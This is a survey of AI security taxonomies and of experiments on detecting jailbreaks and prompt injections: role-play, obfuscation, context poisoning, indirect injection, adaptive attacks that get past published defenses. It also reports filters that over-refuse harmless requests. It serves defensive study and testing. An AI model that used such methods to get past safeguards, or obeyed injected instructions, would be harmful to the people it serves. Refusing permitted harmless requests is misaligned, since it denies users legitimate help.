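Many organizations choose their defenses from a list of security controls instead of from ATT&CK. One of the most widely used lists is NIST SP 800-53, a US government standard with hundreds of controls. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has linked these controls to ATT&CK techniques. The center's analysts read ATT&CK's mitigation advice for each technique and judged which controls matched.

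One of these links connects Brute Force (T1110), in which an attacker guesses passwords, to Unsuccessful Logon Attempts (AC-7), a control that limits consecutive wrong guesses. The link is sensible, but the defender still has a lot to find out.

| What the link leaves open | Why it matters for a limit on guesses |
|---|---|
| Strength | With five guesses an hour, trying 10,000 common passwords on one account takes about 83 days. But an attacker who tries one common password on every account may never reach the limit. |
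| Conditions | The limit has to apply to every login page, including forgotten ones. It doesn't help if the attacker has stolen scrambled passwords and can test guesses on another computer. |
| Cost | Employees who mistype their passwords lose time, and an attacker can lock them out on purpose. |
| Proof | The analysts compared written descriptions. The link doesn't report a test of the same attack with and without the limit. |

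Rahman and Williams (2022) point out in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* that a link doesn't show whether a control stops a technique fully or partly, or whether it is enough by itself. Unsecured Credentials, in which intruders find passwords left in files or other exposed places, has links to 35 controls. Any one of these could be enough, or they could be partial defenses that work only in combination. Rahman and Williams's redundancy score treats such controls as alternatives, but they warn that an organization may need several of them together.

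Rahman and Williams analyzed the links between 298 controls and the 188 techniques in version 10 of ATT&CK. Only 101 controls had a link to any technique, and 53 techniques had no link to any control. A group of 20 controls had links to 134 of the other 135 techniques. They recommend that organizations with no controls start with these 20, a reasonable shortlist that includes basics such as secure settings, limited user rights and protection against malware.

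The conclusion that no existing control can mitigate the 53 unlinked techniques is too strong. The analysts based the links on ATT&CK's own advice, so they had nothing to link when ATT&CK suggested no mitigation for a technique. Unsurprisingly, the seven techniques that attackers use on their own equipment to prepare an attack had no links. Many of the other unlinked techniques use ordinary system features to look around a computer. A control without a link may also be valuable for reasons that ATT&CK doesn't cover.

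Counting links also favors broad controls. System Monitoring came first, with links to 120 techniques. If NIST had divided it into ten narrower controls, each would probably have ranked lower, even though the defenses were the same. Rahman and Williams also scored the risk of each technique by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. They estimated likelihood from the share of ATT&CK's hacking groups and malware that used the technique, and severity from how often it accompanied other tactics rather than from the damage it did. As a result, the ten riskiest techniques included looking up basic information about a computer but not encrypting a victim's files for ransom.

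The insurance evidence, which favors prompt patching, suggests a different order. NIST's control for patching is among the 20 that Rahman and Williams recommend, but it isn't in their top ten by number of techniques. A patch can keep an intruder out, which may be worth more than a control that has some effect on dozens of later steps. Secure settings, however, rank near the top in both approaches.

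Rahman and Williams examined how the links were distributed, not whether the controls worked. Researchers could test the links by choosing linked and unlinked pairs of techniques and controls, then carrying out each technique in several ways with the control on and off. If the links are informative, switching on a linked control should stop or expose many more attacks than switching on an unlinked one.

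The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also linked ATT&CK to the CIS Controls, a shorter list of recommended defenses from the Center for Internet Security, and its *Blog Posts* page recommends using the mapping to assess coverage and find gaps. Rahman and Williams found that 13 of the top 20 CIS controls overlapped with their own 20. The overlap is mildly reassuring, but security specialists with similar training and assumptions wrote both sets, so some agreement was likely whether or not the controls work.

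D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, infers links between attacks and defenses. If an attack creates a certain kind of file and a defense analyzes that kind of file, D3FEND can connect the two. D3FEND's version of MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* technique labels these links "Inferred Relationships". They are a good source of ideas, but they need testing as much as links that an analyst chose. For example, a tool that inspects files might find a hidden document but miss a hidden user account, although both belong to the same technique.

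CAPEC's links to CWE have a firmer basis because they connect an attack to the mistake that makes it possible. Once a programmer fixes that mistake, the attack no longer works there. But many ATT&CK techniques, such as the misuse of PowerShell, can't be linked this way because they don't depend on a mistake that someone can fix.

MITRE has also corrected these links over time. Version 3.8 of CAPEC added 16 and removed four, and version 3.9 added 58 and removed three. In version 3.9, MITRE explained why each pattern still without a link to CWE had none. For social engineering, for example, the reason is that CWE doesn't cover the subject the way CAPEC presents it. ATT&CK would benefit from similar notes on techniques without mitigations, so that readers could tell whether MITRE had looked for a defense and found none or had not yet looked.

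## How current LLM attack taxonomies are built

Like the editors of ATT&CK and CAPEC, people who catalogue attacks on language models have to decide what counts as one attack, which attacks to include, how often to revise the list and how to connect it to defenses. Three organizations publish catalogues and release new editions. MITRE has ATLAS, OWASP has two top-ten lists, and NIST has *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which security staff often call AI 100-2. Academic researchers have published many other schemes, often in a single paper with no plan for later editions.

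| Catalogue | What one entry stands for | Where the entries come from | New editions | Links to defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A technique for attacking an AI system | Research, red-team exercises and real incidents | Monthly | Each mitigation links to particular techniques |
| OWASP's top tens | A broad risk to an application | The judgment of volunteers | 2023 and 2025 for language models, 2026 for agents | Each entry includes advice on prevention |
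| NIST AI 100-2 | A type of attack, grouped by the attacker's goal | Published research and conversations with experts | 2023 and 2025, with a draft in 2026 | Each broad class of attack has a section on mitigations |

### ATLAS and its levels of evidence

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK but is growing much faster. MITRE's change record for September 2025 lists 66 techniques under 15 tactics, and its data file of May 27, 2026 lists 101 techniques under 16 tactics. If a team added no tests in those eight months, its technique coverage would have fallen by about a third. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives an undated total of 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

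Much of the growth concerns AI agents, including most of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques MITRE added in the September 2025 release. One is context poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in an agent's memory or current conversation to influence what the agent does later. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name also covers attacks that make an agent misuse a tool without breaking into the tool itself.

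MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly, with its list of updates covering 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025 and gaps of up to seven months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the team has since switched to monthly releases and a faster way of reporting new incidents. Defenders should hear about new attacks sooner, but a vendor that wants to keep its labels current now has to check them twelve times a year, compared with twice for ATT&CK.

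ATT&CK's entries mostly come from real intrusions. This would be too strict for AI systems, because researchers often find attacks before criminals use them. MITRE therefore includes both kinds in ATLAS and has given each technique a maturity level since September 2025:

| Level | Evidence for the technique |
|---|---|
| Feasible | It has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system |
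| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

Users can now filter the ATLAS chart by maturity. A company with little time could start with the realized techniques, while a model developer might want to prepare for the feasible ones too. This is an improvement on a list that doesn't separate laboratory results from criminal campaigns. But each level applies to a whole technique, so one incident with a crude version makes the technique realized, even if its more sophisticated versions have worked only in a laboratory. The level also doesn't show how common the attacks are.

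MITRE links the mitigations in ATLAS to techniques, as it does in ATT&CK. An unsigned summary, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), lists 32 mitigations in the February 2026 release, for 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques. In both catalogues, the links don't show how well a mitigation works. Cunningham and Dotter describe a possible way to measure this. MITRE's partners have helped write attack scenarios, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, and code that lets testers switch between models. Testers could run the same scenario with and without a linked mitigation.

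### OWASP's two top tens

OWASP, the non-profit behind the web security lists in the medical records experiments, publishes a *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, ranks prompt injection first. It also includes excessive agency, the design mistake of giving an AI system more permissions or independence than it needs. The list therefore combines attacks, like those in CAPEC, with weaknesses, like those in CWE. This suits developers because removing a permission is easier than stopping every attempt to misuse it.

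Each entry gives examples of possible attacks and advice on preventing them, so a developer doesn't have to look up defenses elsewhere. But ten entries are too few to distinguish many attack methods, and an application team could address all ten without testing more than one kind of jailbreak.

OWASP's numbers also change meaning between editions. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 list and is excessive agency in the 2025 list. OWASP adds the year to the number to prevent confusion, but a report that cites only "LLM06" is ambiguous. ATT&CK's TA0005 also changed meaning when MITRE split Defense Evasion.

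In December 2025 OWASP published a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, dated 2026. Its first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker redirects an agent to a different goal. An instruction hidden in an email could therefore count as prompt injection on one OWASP list, because of how the attacker got in, and as goal hijacking on the other, because of its effect on the agent. Someone who adds up incidents from both lists could count this one twice.

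### NIST's index

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each type of attack an identifier. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), Vassilev lists several purposes for the index, including more precise references, university courses and products that check compliance. The last of these is close to a use that MITRE's staff warned against when they told users not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist.

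The index arranges attacks on generative AI under five headings. Four cover violations of availability, integrity, privacy and restrictions on misuse, and the fifth covers attacks on the supply chain. Its 13 identifiers appear in 20 listings because some attacks can serve several goals. Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018), for example, appears under all four kinds of violation.

NIST hasn't applied this approach consistently. Prompt injection has the same number wherever it appears, but model poisoning, which means tampering with the model itself, has three: NISTAML.011, .026 and .051. Someone searching for defenses against model poisoning would need all three. In June 2025, NIST also reported an error on the page where the 2025 edition's index begins, which it planned to correct in a later update or revision.

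The report divides its mitigation advice into sections on attacks through the user's own prompts, instructions hidden in outside material, and the supply chain. It also explains the limits of widely used defenses, which a bare link would omit. But a reader who wants a defense against one particular kind of jailbreak has to search the text for it.

NIST planned to update the report every year, but there was no 2024 edition. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition on November 9, with comments due by December 18. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102. The 2025 edition had less than a page on the security of agents. According to NIST's announcement, the draft concentrates on agents and adds a second index for attacks on agentic systems. NIST also now writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI". Companies that search documents for NIST's terms may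 have to update their searches, even where the attacks are the same.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

These catalogues also distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections differently. NIST calls hidden instructions indirect prompt injection and gives them a separate identifier, NISTAML.015. It uses "prompt injection" alone for direct attacks, in which the attacker types the instructions. OWASP uses the term for both direct and indirect attacks and treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. ATLAS lists LLM Prompt Injection and LLM Jailbreak as separate techniques.

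NIST has no identifier for jailbreaks. Vassilev defines misuse as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use, which is what a jailbreak does. In NIST's index, a jailbreak is therefore a prompt injection with misuse as its goal. To identify one, an analyst would have to record the goal as well as the number NISTAML.018, because that number also covers direct prompts meant to extract private data or disrupt the service.

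The difference affects which defenses make sense. A provider can suspend a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks. But if a customer's agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, suspending the customer punishes the victim and leaves the page online. Limiting what the agent can do after reading untrusted material would be more useful. If a company reported one total for "prompt injection", that total could fall because the company had banned some abusive users, even though its customers' agents remained just as exposed to hidden instructions.

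### Three academic principles

Academic schemes usually divide jailbreaks much more finely than NIST's single identifier does, but they use different criteria. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt. It first separates attacks that change the forbidden question from those that don't, then divides the first group by how they change it.

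| Class | How the attacker produces the prompt |
|---|---|
| Human-based | Takes a prompt that people have shared online |
| Obfuscation-based | Disguises the question, for example by translating it |
| Heuristic-based | Uses a program that makes many variations and searches for one that works |
| Feedback-based | Uses a program that revises the prompt in response to the result of each attempt |
| Fine-tuning-based | Trains another language model to write the prompt |
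| Generation-parameter-based | Leaves the question alone and changes the settings that control how the model chooses its words |

This scheme gives some indication of the attacker's resources, since anyone can copy a prompt but few people can train a model. It may also help predict which defenses work. Heuristic attacks often start from prompts that people wrote, so the results look alike and a filter can learn to recognize them. One filter reduced the success rate of the strongest heuristic attack to zero. Two feedback-based attacks, which produced more varied and natural prompts, still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight tested defenses switched on.

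But the classes are less uniform than this contrast suggests. Chu and colleagues measured the share of forbidden questions that each attack got a model to answer, averaged over the models they tested. Within the obfuscation class, the averages ranged from 16% for simple encoding to 63% for an attack that used harmless-looking synonyms. A defender who knows only that an attack uses obfuscation would therefore know little about how dangerous it is. The distinction between heuristic and feedback-based attacks is also slight, because a program that makes variations still needs some signal to decide which to keep.

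*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into four classes by the weakness in the model's training that they exploit. In mismatched generalization, the model understands a kind of input, such as a rare language, that its safety training didn't cover well. In competing objectives, one aim of training, such as following instructions, conflicts with another, such as refusing harmful requests. A lack of adversarial robustness lets small, deliberate changes to the input alter the model's behavior. The fourth class covers attacks that combine these weaknesses.

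A developer might find this scheme more useful because it helps identify a fix. More safety training in rare languages could help with the first weakness but would do little for the second. However, the weakness isn't evident from the prompt, so an analyst has to infer why the model failed, and two analysts could reasonably disagree. The mixed class could also become a catch-all if attackers routinely combine methods.

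A third approach allows several labels for each attack. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues reviewed 272 papers published up to May 2026 and built three linked taxonomies of attacks, defenses and model weaknesses. They used GPT-4.1 for a rough first sort, then read the papers and assigned the labels themselves.

Their attack taxonomy first divides attacks by the attacker's access. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box attackers can inspect or change the model. These two categories contain 22 subcategories, such as splitting a request into innocent-looking parts or escalating gradually over a conversation. Some white-box methods, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards, aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense because they don't depend on an input. The defense taxonomy separates detecting an attack from mitigating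 it, then classifies defenses by where they act, such as on the user's input or during training.

Hong and colleagues also tested attacks against defenses instead of linking them only in theory. They ran 20 attacks and nine defenses on 11 models with the same 100 harmful requests. Leaving out a single method could reverse which of two attack categories looked stronger, so comparisons between whole categories can mislead. They also found that a low success rate sometimes meant that the model had failed to carry out the disguised request, not that it had refused. A category with a low average success rate may therefore still be dangerous.

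The three schemes suit different people. Filter designers need to know what attack prompts look like and how quickly they change, while people who train models need to know what went wrong in training. Using multiple labels can serve both groups, but it takes longer and gives analysts more chances to disagree. None of these papers seems to have measured how often independent analysts choose the same label, although inconsistent labelling was a serious problem with ATT&CK.

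### One role-play request under six schemes

Suppose a user asks a model to play a fictional character who answers a question the model would normally refuse. The labels below for this request follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak | The user is trying to get around the model's safeguards |
| OWASP's list for language models | LLM01, Prompt Injection | OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection |
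| NIST AI 100-2 | Prompt Injection, under Misuse Violations | The user wants output that the system's owner has restricted |
| Chu and colleagues | Human-based, heuristic-based, feedback-based or fine-tuning-based | The class depends on who or what wrote the request |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Probably competing objectives | Playing the character conflicts with refusing the question |
| Hong and colleagues | Intent Concealment and Behavior Vulnerabilities | The story hides the user's purpose, and the request exploits the model's willingness to play a role |

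The first three schemes broadly agree, largely because their categories are too coarse for much disagreement. Chu and colleagues' scheme can put two identical requests in different classes, because it labels a request human-based if a user copied it from a website and fine-tuning-based if a specially trained model wrote it. Someone who saw only the text couldn't tell which label was right.

Suppose a provider finds 100 such requests in its records, of which people copied 60 from a website and a specially trained model wrote 40. The three schemes would produce very different statistics. Chu and colleagues' scheme would classify 60% of the attacks as human-based and 40% as fine-tuning-based. Peláez-González and colleagues' scheme would probably classify all 100 as exploiting competing objectives. Hong and colleagues' scheme would give every request two labels and the 40 machine-written ones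 a third, for attacks that language models generate, making 240 labels in total.

All these counts could be correct. The provider can see from the 60–40 split that it could stop many of the attacks by recognizing known prompts. Because the attacks share a single weakness, a change in training might also work against all of them. But if two laboratories used different schemes and published only percentages, readers couldn't tell whether their attackers behaved differently.

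### Attack methods and harmful content

The academic schemes above classify attacks by method, whereas lists of harmful content classify them by what the attacker wants. In the role-play example, the method would be the same whether the user asked for malware, medical misinformation or copyrighted song lyrics.

Chu and colleagues classify attacks separately from the content they are used to obtain. They define six classes of attack, and they drew 16 categories of forbidden content from the usage policies of five companies. They wrote or selected ten questions for each category and tried every attack on all 160, so their results can show whether an attack works only on some categories. A test with one role-play prompt for each category would cover all the content but only 16 of the 96 combinations of attack class and content category.

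Content lists also change when companies revise their policies, so an ordinary request can become a jailbreak attempt without any change in attackers' methods. The lists can differ by region and product as well. Chu and colleagues marked some categories as specific to certain regions, and one product might forbid a question that another accepts.

Anthropic's list for its Fable 5 model sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it and low-risk if they could. The same request may therefore move to the less restricted low-risk category as those models improve.

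Organizations don't agree on what belongs on these lists either. NIST has an identifier for attacks that extract a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to a model), and OWASP's 2025 list includes leaked system prompts. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent these leaks because it publishes its system prompts. A tester who counted a revealed system prompt as a successful attack would penalize Anthropic for disclosing public information.

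### Severity scores without common identifiers

Classifying a jailbreak doesn't show how serious it is. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software.

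Evaluators score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

Raters add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the problem soon. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

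A jailbreak's CJS score depends on when it is assigned. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today any scanner can find it, so the same jailbreak gets CJS-0. A score can also rise after a jailbreak method is published, because attackers can find the method more easily. An old CJS rating without a date could therefore overstate or understate a jailbreak's current severity.

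0DIN, a program that pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, uses a different scale, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, which runs from 0 to 10. According to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), the score draws on tests of how much prohibited content the model produced in areas such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 70% as the passing threshold for some of these tests. This emphasis on content differs from Anthropic's. A detailed answer copied from a public textbook could do well on such a test but would add little to what an attacker already had.

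Neither scale appears to have become a shared standard by early December 2026. Anthropic called its scale an early draft and wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. The research organization FAR.AI similarly argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that laboratories have described their safeguards in their own terms. In response, it broke jailbreaks into basic components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against competing models. This gives buyers a common test for comparing models but doesn't establish shared names for individual jailbreaks.

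No laboratory or standards body appears to have adopted such names either. The identifiers in ATLAS and NIST's index refer to types of attack, like those in ATT&CK and CAPEC. Jailbreaks have no widely used equivalent of the CVE number, which lets a researcher, a software company and its customers know they are discussing the same flaw. If two researchers report similar role-play prompts to two laboratories, the laboratories have no standard way to record whether they have received the same jailbreak.

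Jailbreaks would be harder to number than software flaws, which a CVE record can tie to particular versions of a product. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, fail after a small update and work again when reworded. Whoever assigned the numbers would have to record which model versions the jailbreak worked on and when, and decide how much rewording calls for a new number.

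## Experiments on taxonomy-guided defense of language models

A taxonomy of jailbreaks might help defenders even without agreed names for individual jailbreaks. For example, a developer could give it to a model that screens conversations, or use it to choose training examples for a filter. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) tested the first idea most directly, by measuring whether GPT-5 recognized more jailbreaks when it had a taxonomy to consult.

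### A red-teaming challenge in Rome

To collect attacks, the researchers gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model that works in Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from getting biased or harmful answers to extracting a secret word from the model's instructions. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, averaging about three attack prompts each. The attacks succeeded in 185 dialogues, or 13.6%.

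Giarrusso and colleagues labeled the dialogues by hand, using a taxonomy of seven attack families. They based it on earlier classifications and refined it after seeing what the students did. Most dialogues have several labels because the students often combined methods.

| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Prepares the ground with earlier messages, examples or false claims | 198 | 17.2% |
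| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or puts the request in a harmless-looking setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses arguments, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with a complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds a goal that clashes with refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or access | 100 | 11.0% |
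| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | Simply asks | 110 | 6.4% |

The students did better with a technique than without one, but the ranking of the seven families is less reliable. If the dialogues were independent, a gap as large as the one between data poisoning and obfuscation would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Seven families give 21 pairs to compare, so one such gap isn't surprising. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Students succeeded in 48% of their attempts to make the model break an arbitrary rule, so any method they favored for that task would look effective.

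### GPT-5 with and without the taxonomy

The detection test used 91 of the successful dialogues. The researchers left out attacks on the system's own rules and secrets, because whether the user meant harm was a matter of opinion. GPT-5 read the user's messages and either named a jailbreak technique or answered "benign".

| GPT-5's result | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Detected the jailbreak with and without the taxonomy | 58 |
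| Detected it only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected it only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed it both times | 18 |

The taxonomy raised detection from 65.9% to 78.0% and reduced missed jailbreaks from 31 to 20. Of the 15 dialogues where the result changed, 13 were detected only with the taxonomy and 2 only without it. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the improvement on these dialogues is probably real. The improvement was largest for attempts to make the model invent facts, and almost absent for requests that could cause non-physical harm.

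However, the test included no harmless dialogues. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and the taxonomy might just have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain a jailbreak. At the measured rates, the taxonomy would help GPT-5 catch about 12 more of them. If it also raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point, GPT-5 would wrongly flag another 999 conversations.

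It's also unclear which part of the taxonomy helped. Giarrusso and colleagues compared it with no taxonomy, but not with the same descriptions in random order or with general advice of the same length. The descriptions may have helped just as much without the grouping. And since the researchers had refined the taxonomy using the same challenge, the test provides little evidence of how well the taxonomy works on methods the students didn't think of.

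In a second test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques in each dialogue. With the taxonomy, it found 26% of the families that the researchers had labeled, up from 22% without it, and 20% of the more specific techniques, up from 14%. Some of this gain may come from vocabulary, because without the taxonomy GPT-5 used its own terms and the researchers had to match them to the nearest category. Like the students in Savchenko's ATT&CK exercises, GPT-5 was much better at detecting attacks than at identifying the techniques used. Its performance is good enough for blocking a conversation, but not for measuring how common each attack is.

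*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) made a similar comparison that did count false alarms. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged 10,054 prompts, some harmless and some containing indirect prompt injections, and Fomin varied what it was told.

| Instructions to the judge | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Instructions that name indirect prompt injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
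| Instructions with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Instructions to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the class of attack doubled detection and reduced false alarms, so the benefit here can't have come only from a greater tendency to flag messages. But the judge still missed three-quarters of the attacks, and a few examples helped more than the name did. The "security analyst" caught nearly every attack but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

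### From one example to a whole class

Defenders can also use classes of attack to decide what a filter should learn. In 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked how much a filter could learn from a single example of each class. They chose six jailbreak strategies and assumed that the provider of a model had seen one successful attack of each kind. Their most effective method had three steps:

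1. A language model wrote imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
2. They trained an existing filter on the examples, the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.
3. They adjusted the filter's threshold so that it would refuse as many harmless prompts as before.

They then attacked three models that used the filter, including GPT-4o. Some attacks had the same form as the examples, while others were variants not among the examples, such as the same strategy with an added disguise. Averaged over the models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 99.6% for the known forms and by 93.6% for the variants. This means that about 4 of every 1,000 previously successful attacks still worked for the known forms, and about 64 of every 1,000 for the variants.

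Without the imitations, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text patterns that matched the examples. These patterns worked well on the known forms but lost much more of their effect on the variants. Bianco's pyramid would predict this, because an attacker can change the wording of a prompt more easily than the strategy behind it.

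The trained filter refused harmless requests only slightly more often than the original when tested on real questions that people had asked ChatGPT. The test may slightly understate the increase, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection.

All the variants belonged to the six strategies in the training data. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can generalize within a class of attack, but Peng and colleagues didn't test the filter on any other strategy.

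### Collections and classes left out of training

Fomin's main experiment came closer to testing new classes. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections, and just under half of the prompts were malicious. The detector looked for signs of an attack in a language model's internal activity as the model processed each prompt. Fomin measured how often the detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It did so 99.6% of the time when the test prompts came from collections used in training, but 91.2% of the time when they came from a collection left out of training. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

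One likely reason is that the detector partly learned to recognize the collections. Some contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so recognizing these collections is enough to classify their prompts correctly. A separate program identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. At its standard setting, the detector flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts from unseen collections overall, but over 17% of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron.

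Fomin also left out all the collections devoted to one class of attack.

| Class of attack | Accuracy with one collection left out | Accuracy with all collections of that class left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 62.3% | 61.6% |

Training on another collection of the same class helped a great deal for plain harmful requests but hardly at all for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because several mixed collections, some containing jailbreaks, apparently stayed in the training data. Accuracy also varied widely within a class. When tested on collections left out of training one at a time, the detector got 99% of prompts right in one collection of indirect prompt injections and 63% in another. A defender who knows only that an attack is an indirect prompt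 injection therefore can't predict whether this detector will catch it.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much better results on unfamiliar classes, using a defense that adjusts selected parts of the language model itself. The defense rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. The version trained without jailbreaks let through 98.5% of harmless requests on one measure but had an over-refusal rate of 10.3% on another, presumably because the second used harmless requests that look dangerous.

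If a defense can recognize a harmful request under any disguise, developers don't need training examples of every disguise, so a complete catalogue would be less valuable for training, though still useful for testing. But these test attacks were fixed, and nobody designed them to defeat this defense.

### A commercial filter before and after each new threat

The clearest comparison of known and new threats comes from a product in use, a filter that the security company Sangfor retrains whenever its staff confirm a new threat. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Sangfor employees, tested successive versions of the filter on real customer traffic for six threats from April to June 2026. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed attacks and false alarms and reach 100 if there are neither.

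| Threat, in order of appearance | Original filter | After training on the earlier threats | After training on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | (first threat) | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
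| Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Training on earlier threats added 3 to 11 points, and training on the threat itself then added another 11 to 74. Some of these threats have little in common, since three are new subjects and three are new disguises, so it's not surprising that training on one helped little with the next. The filter did generalize within a class, and its final version scored 92 to 97 on published attacks that used the same three disguises but were not in its training data.

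The original filter's mistakes also differed by threat. It missed more than half of the harmful requests about gambling. With role play, it caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After training on role play, it caught about 98% of the harmful requests and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in prompt injection detectors, which failed mainly by flagging harmless text when the format of the text changed, such as when a prompt arrived inside a block of data.

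Sangfor deals with this by making about half of the generated examples for each threat harmless. Some resemble the harmful ones, such as a request for advice on avoiding gambling. An attack catalogue could also include harmless look-alikes in each entry. Otherwise, a filter trained on its entries may learn to block all role play, and a test based on them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### What a score on known attacks leaves out

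*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that works much like an automated attack catalogue. It stores known jailbreak prompts and summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and regularly searches the web for more. When a user sends a prompt, the system checks whether it resembles a stored prompt, then whether it follows a known strategy. Finally, the system compares the model's answer with answers from past jailbreaks.

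In tests on three older models with weak safeguards, GuardrailAgent detected 93% to 94% of attacks, about 20 percentage points more than the next-best filter, Llama Guard 4. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Its check on the user's prompt took almost seven seconds on average, a noticeable delay for a chatbot.

GuardrailAgent learned from public collections and papers, and the test attacks also came from public collections, so this was largely a test on known methods. Even so, with GPT-3.5 as the target, the system detected 94% of all attacks but only 70% of those from PAIR, a program that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers. An attacker who knew this and used only PAIR would get 30% of prompts past the defense instead of 6%. The overall score also depends on how many prompts of each kind are in the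 test, so dropping PAIR would raise the score without any change in the defense.

Chang and colleagues tried two kinds of adaptive attack. In one, they added text meant to make the system uncertain whether a prompt was an attack, but this didn't reliably work. In the other, they reworded jailbreaks to be less similar to the stored prompts. More of them got past the first check, but the strategy summaries caught enough of them that detection at the input stage improved overall. This supports cataloguing strategies as well as individual prompts. But the rewording targeted only one of the system's checks, and a determined attacker would try to get past all of them.

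In a 2025 study that Fomin cites, adaptive attackers got past twelve recently published defenses that had low attack success rates on fixed test sets. A high score on a catalogue's attacks therefore shows that a defense can handle those attacks in roughly their recorded form, but not how it would do against an attacker who adapts. A low score is more informative, because a defense that fails against published attacks will also fail against anyone who looks them up.

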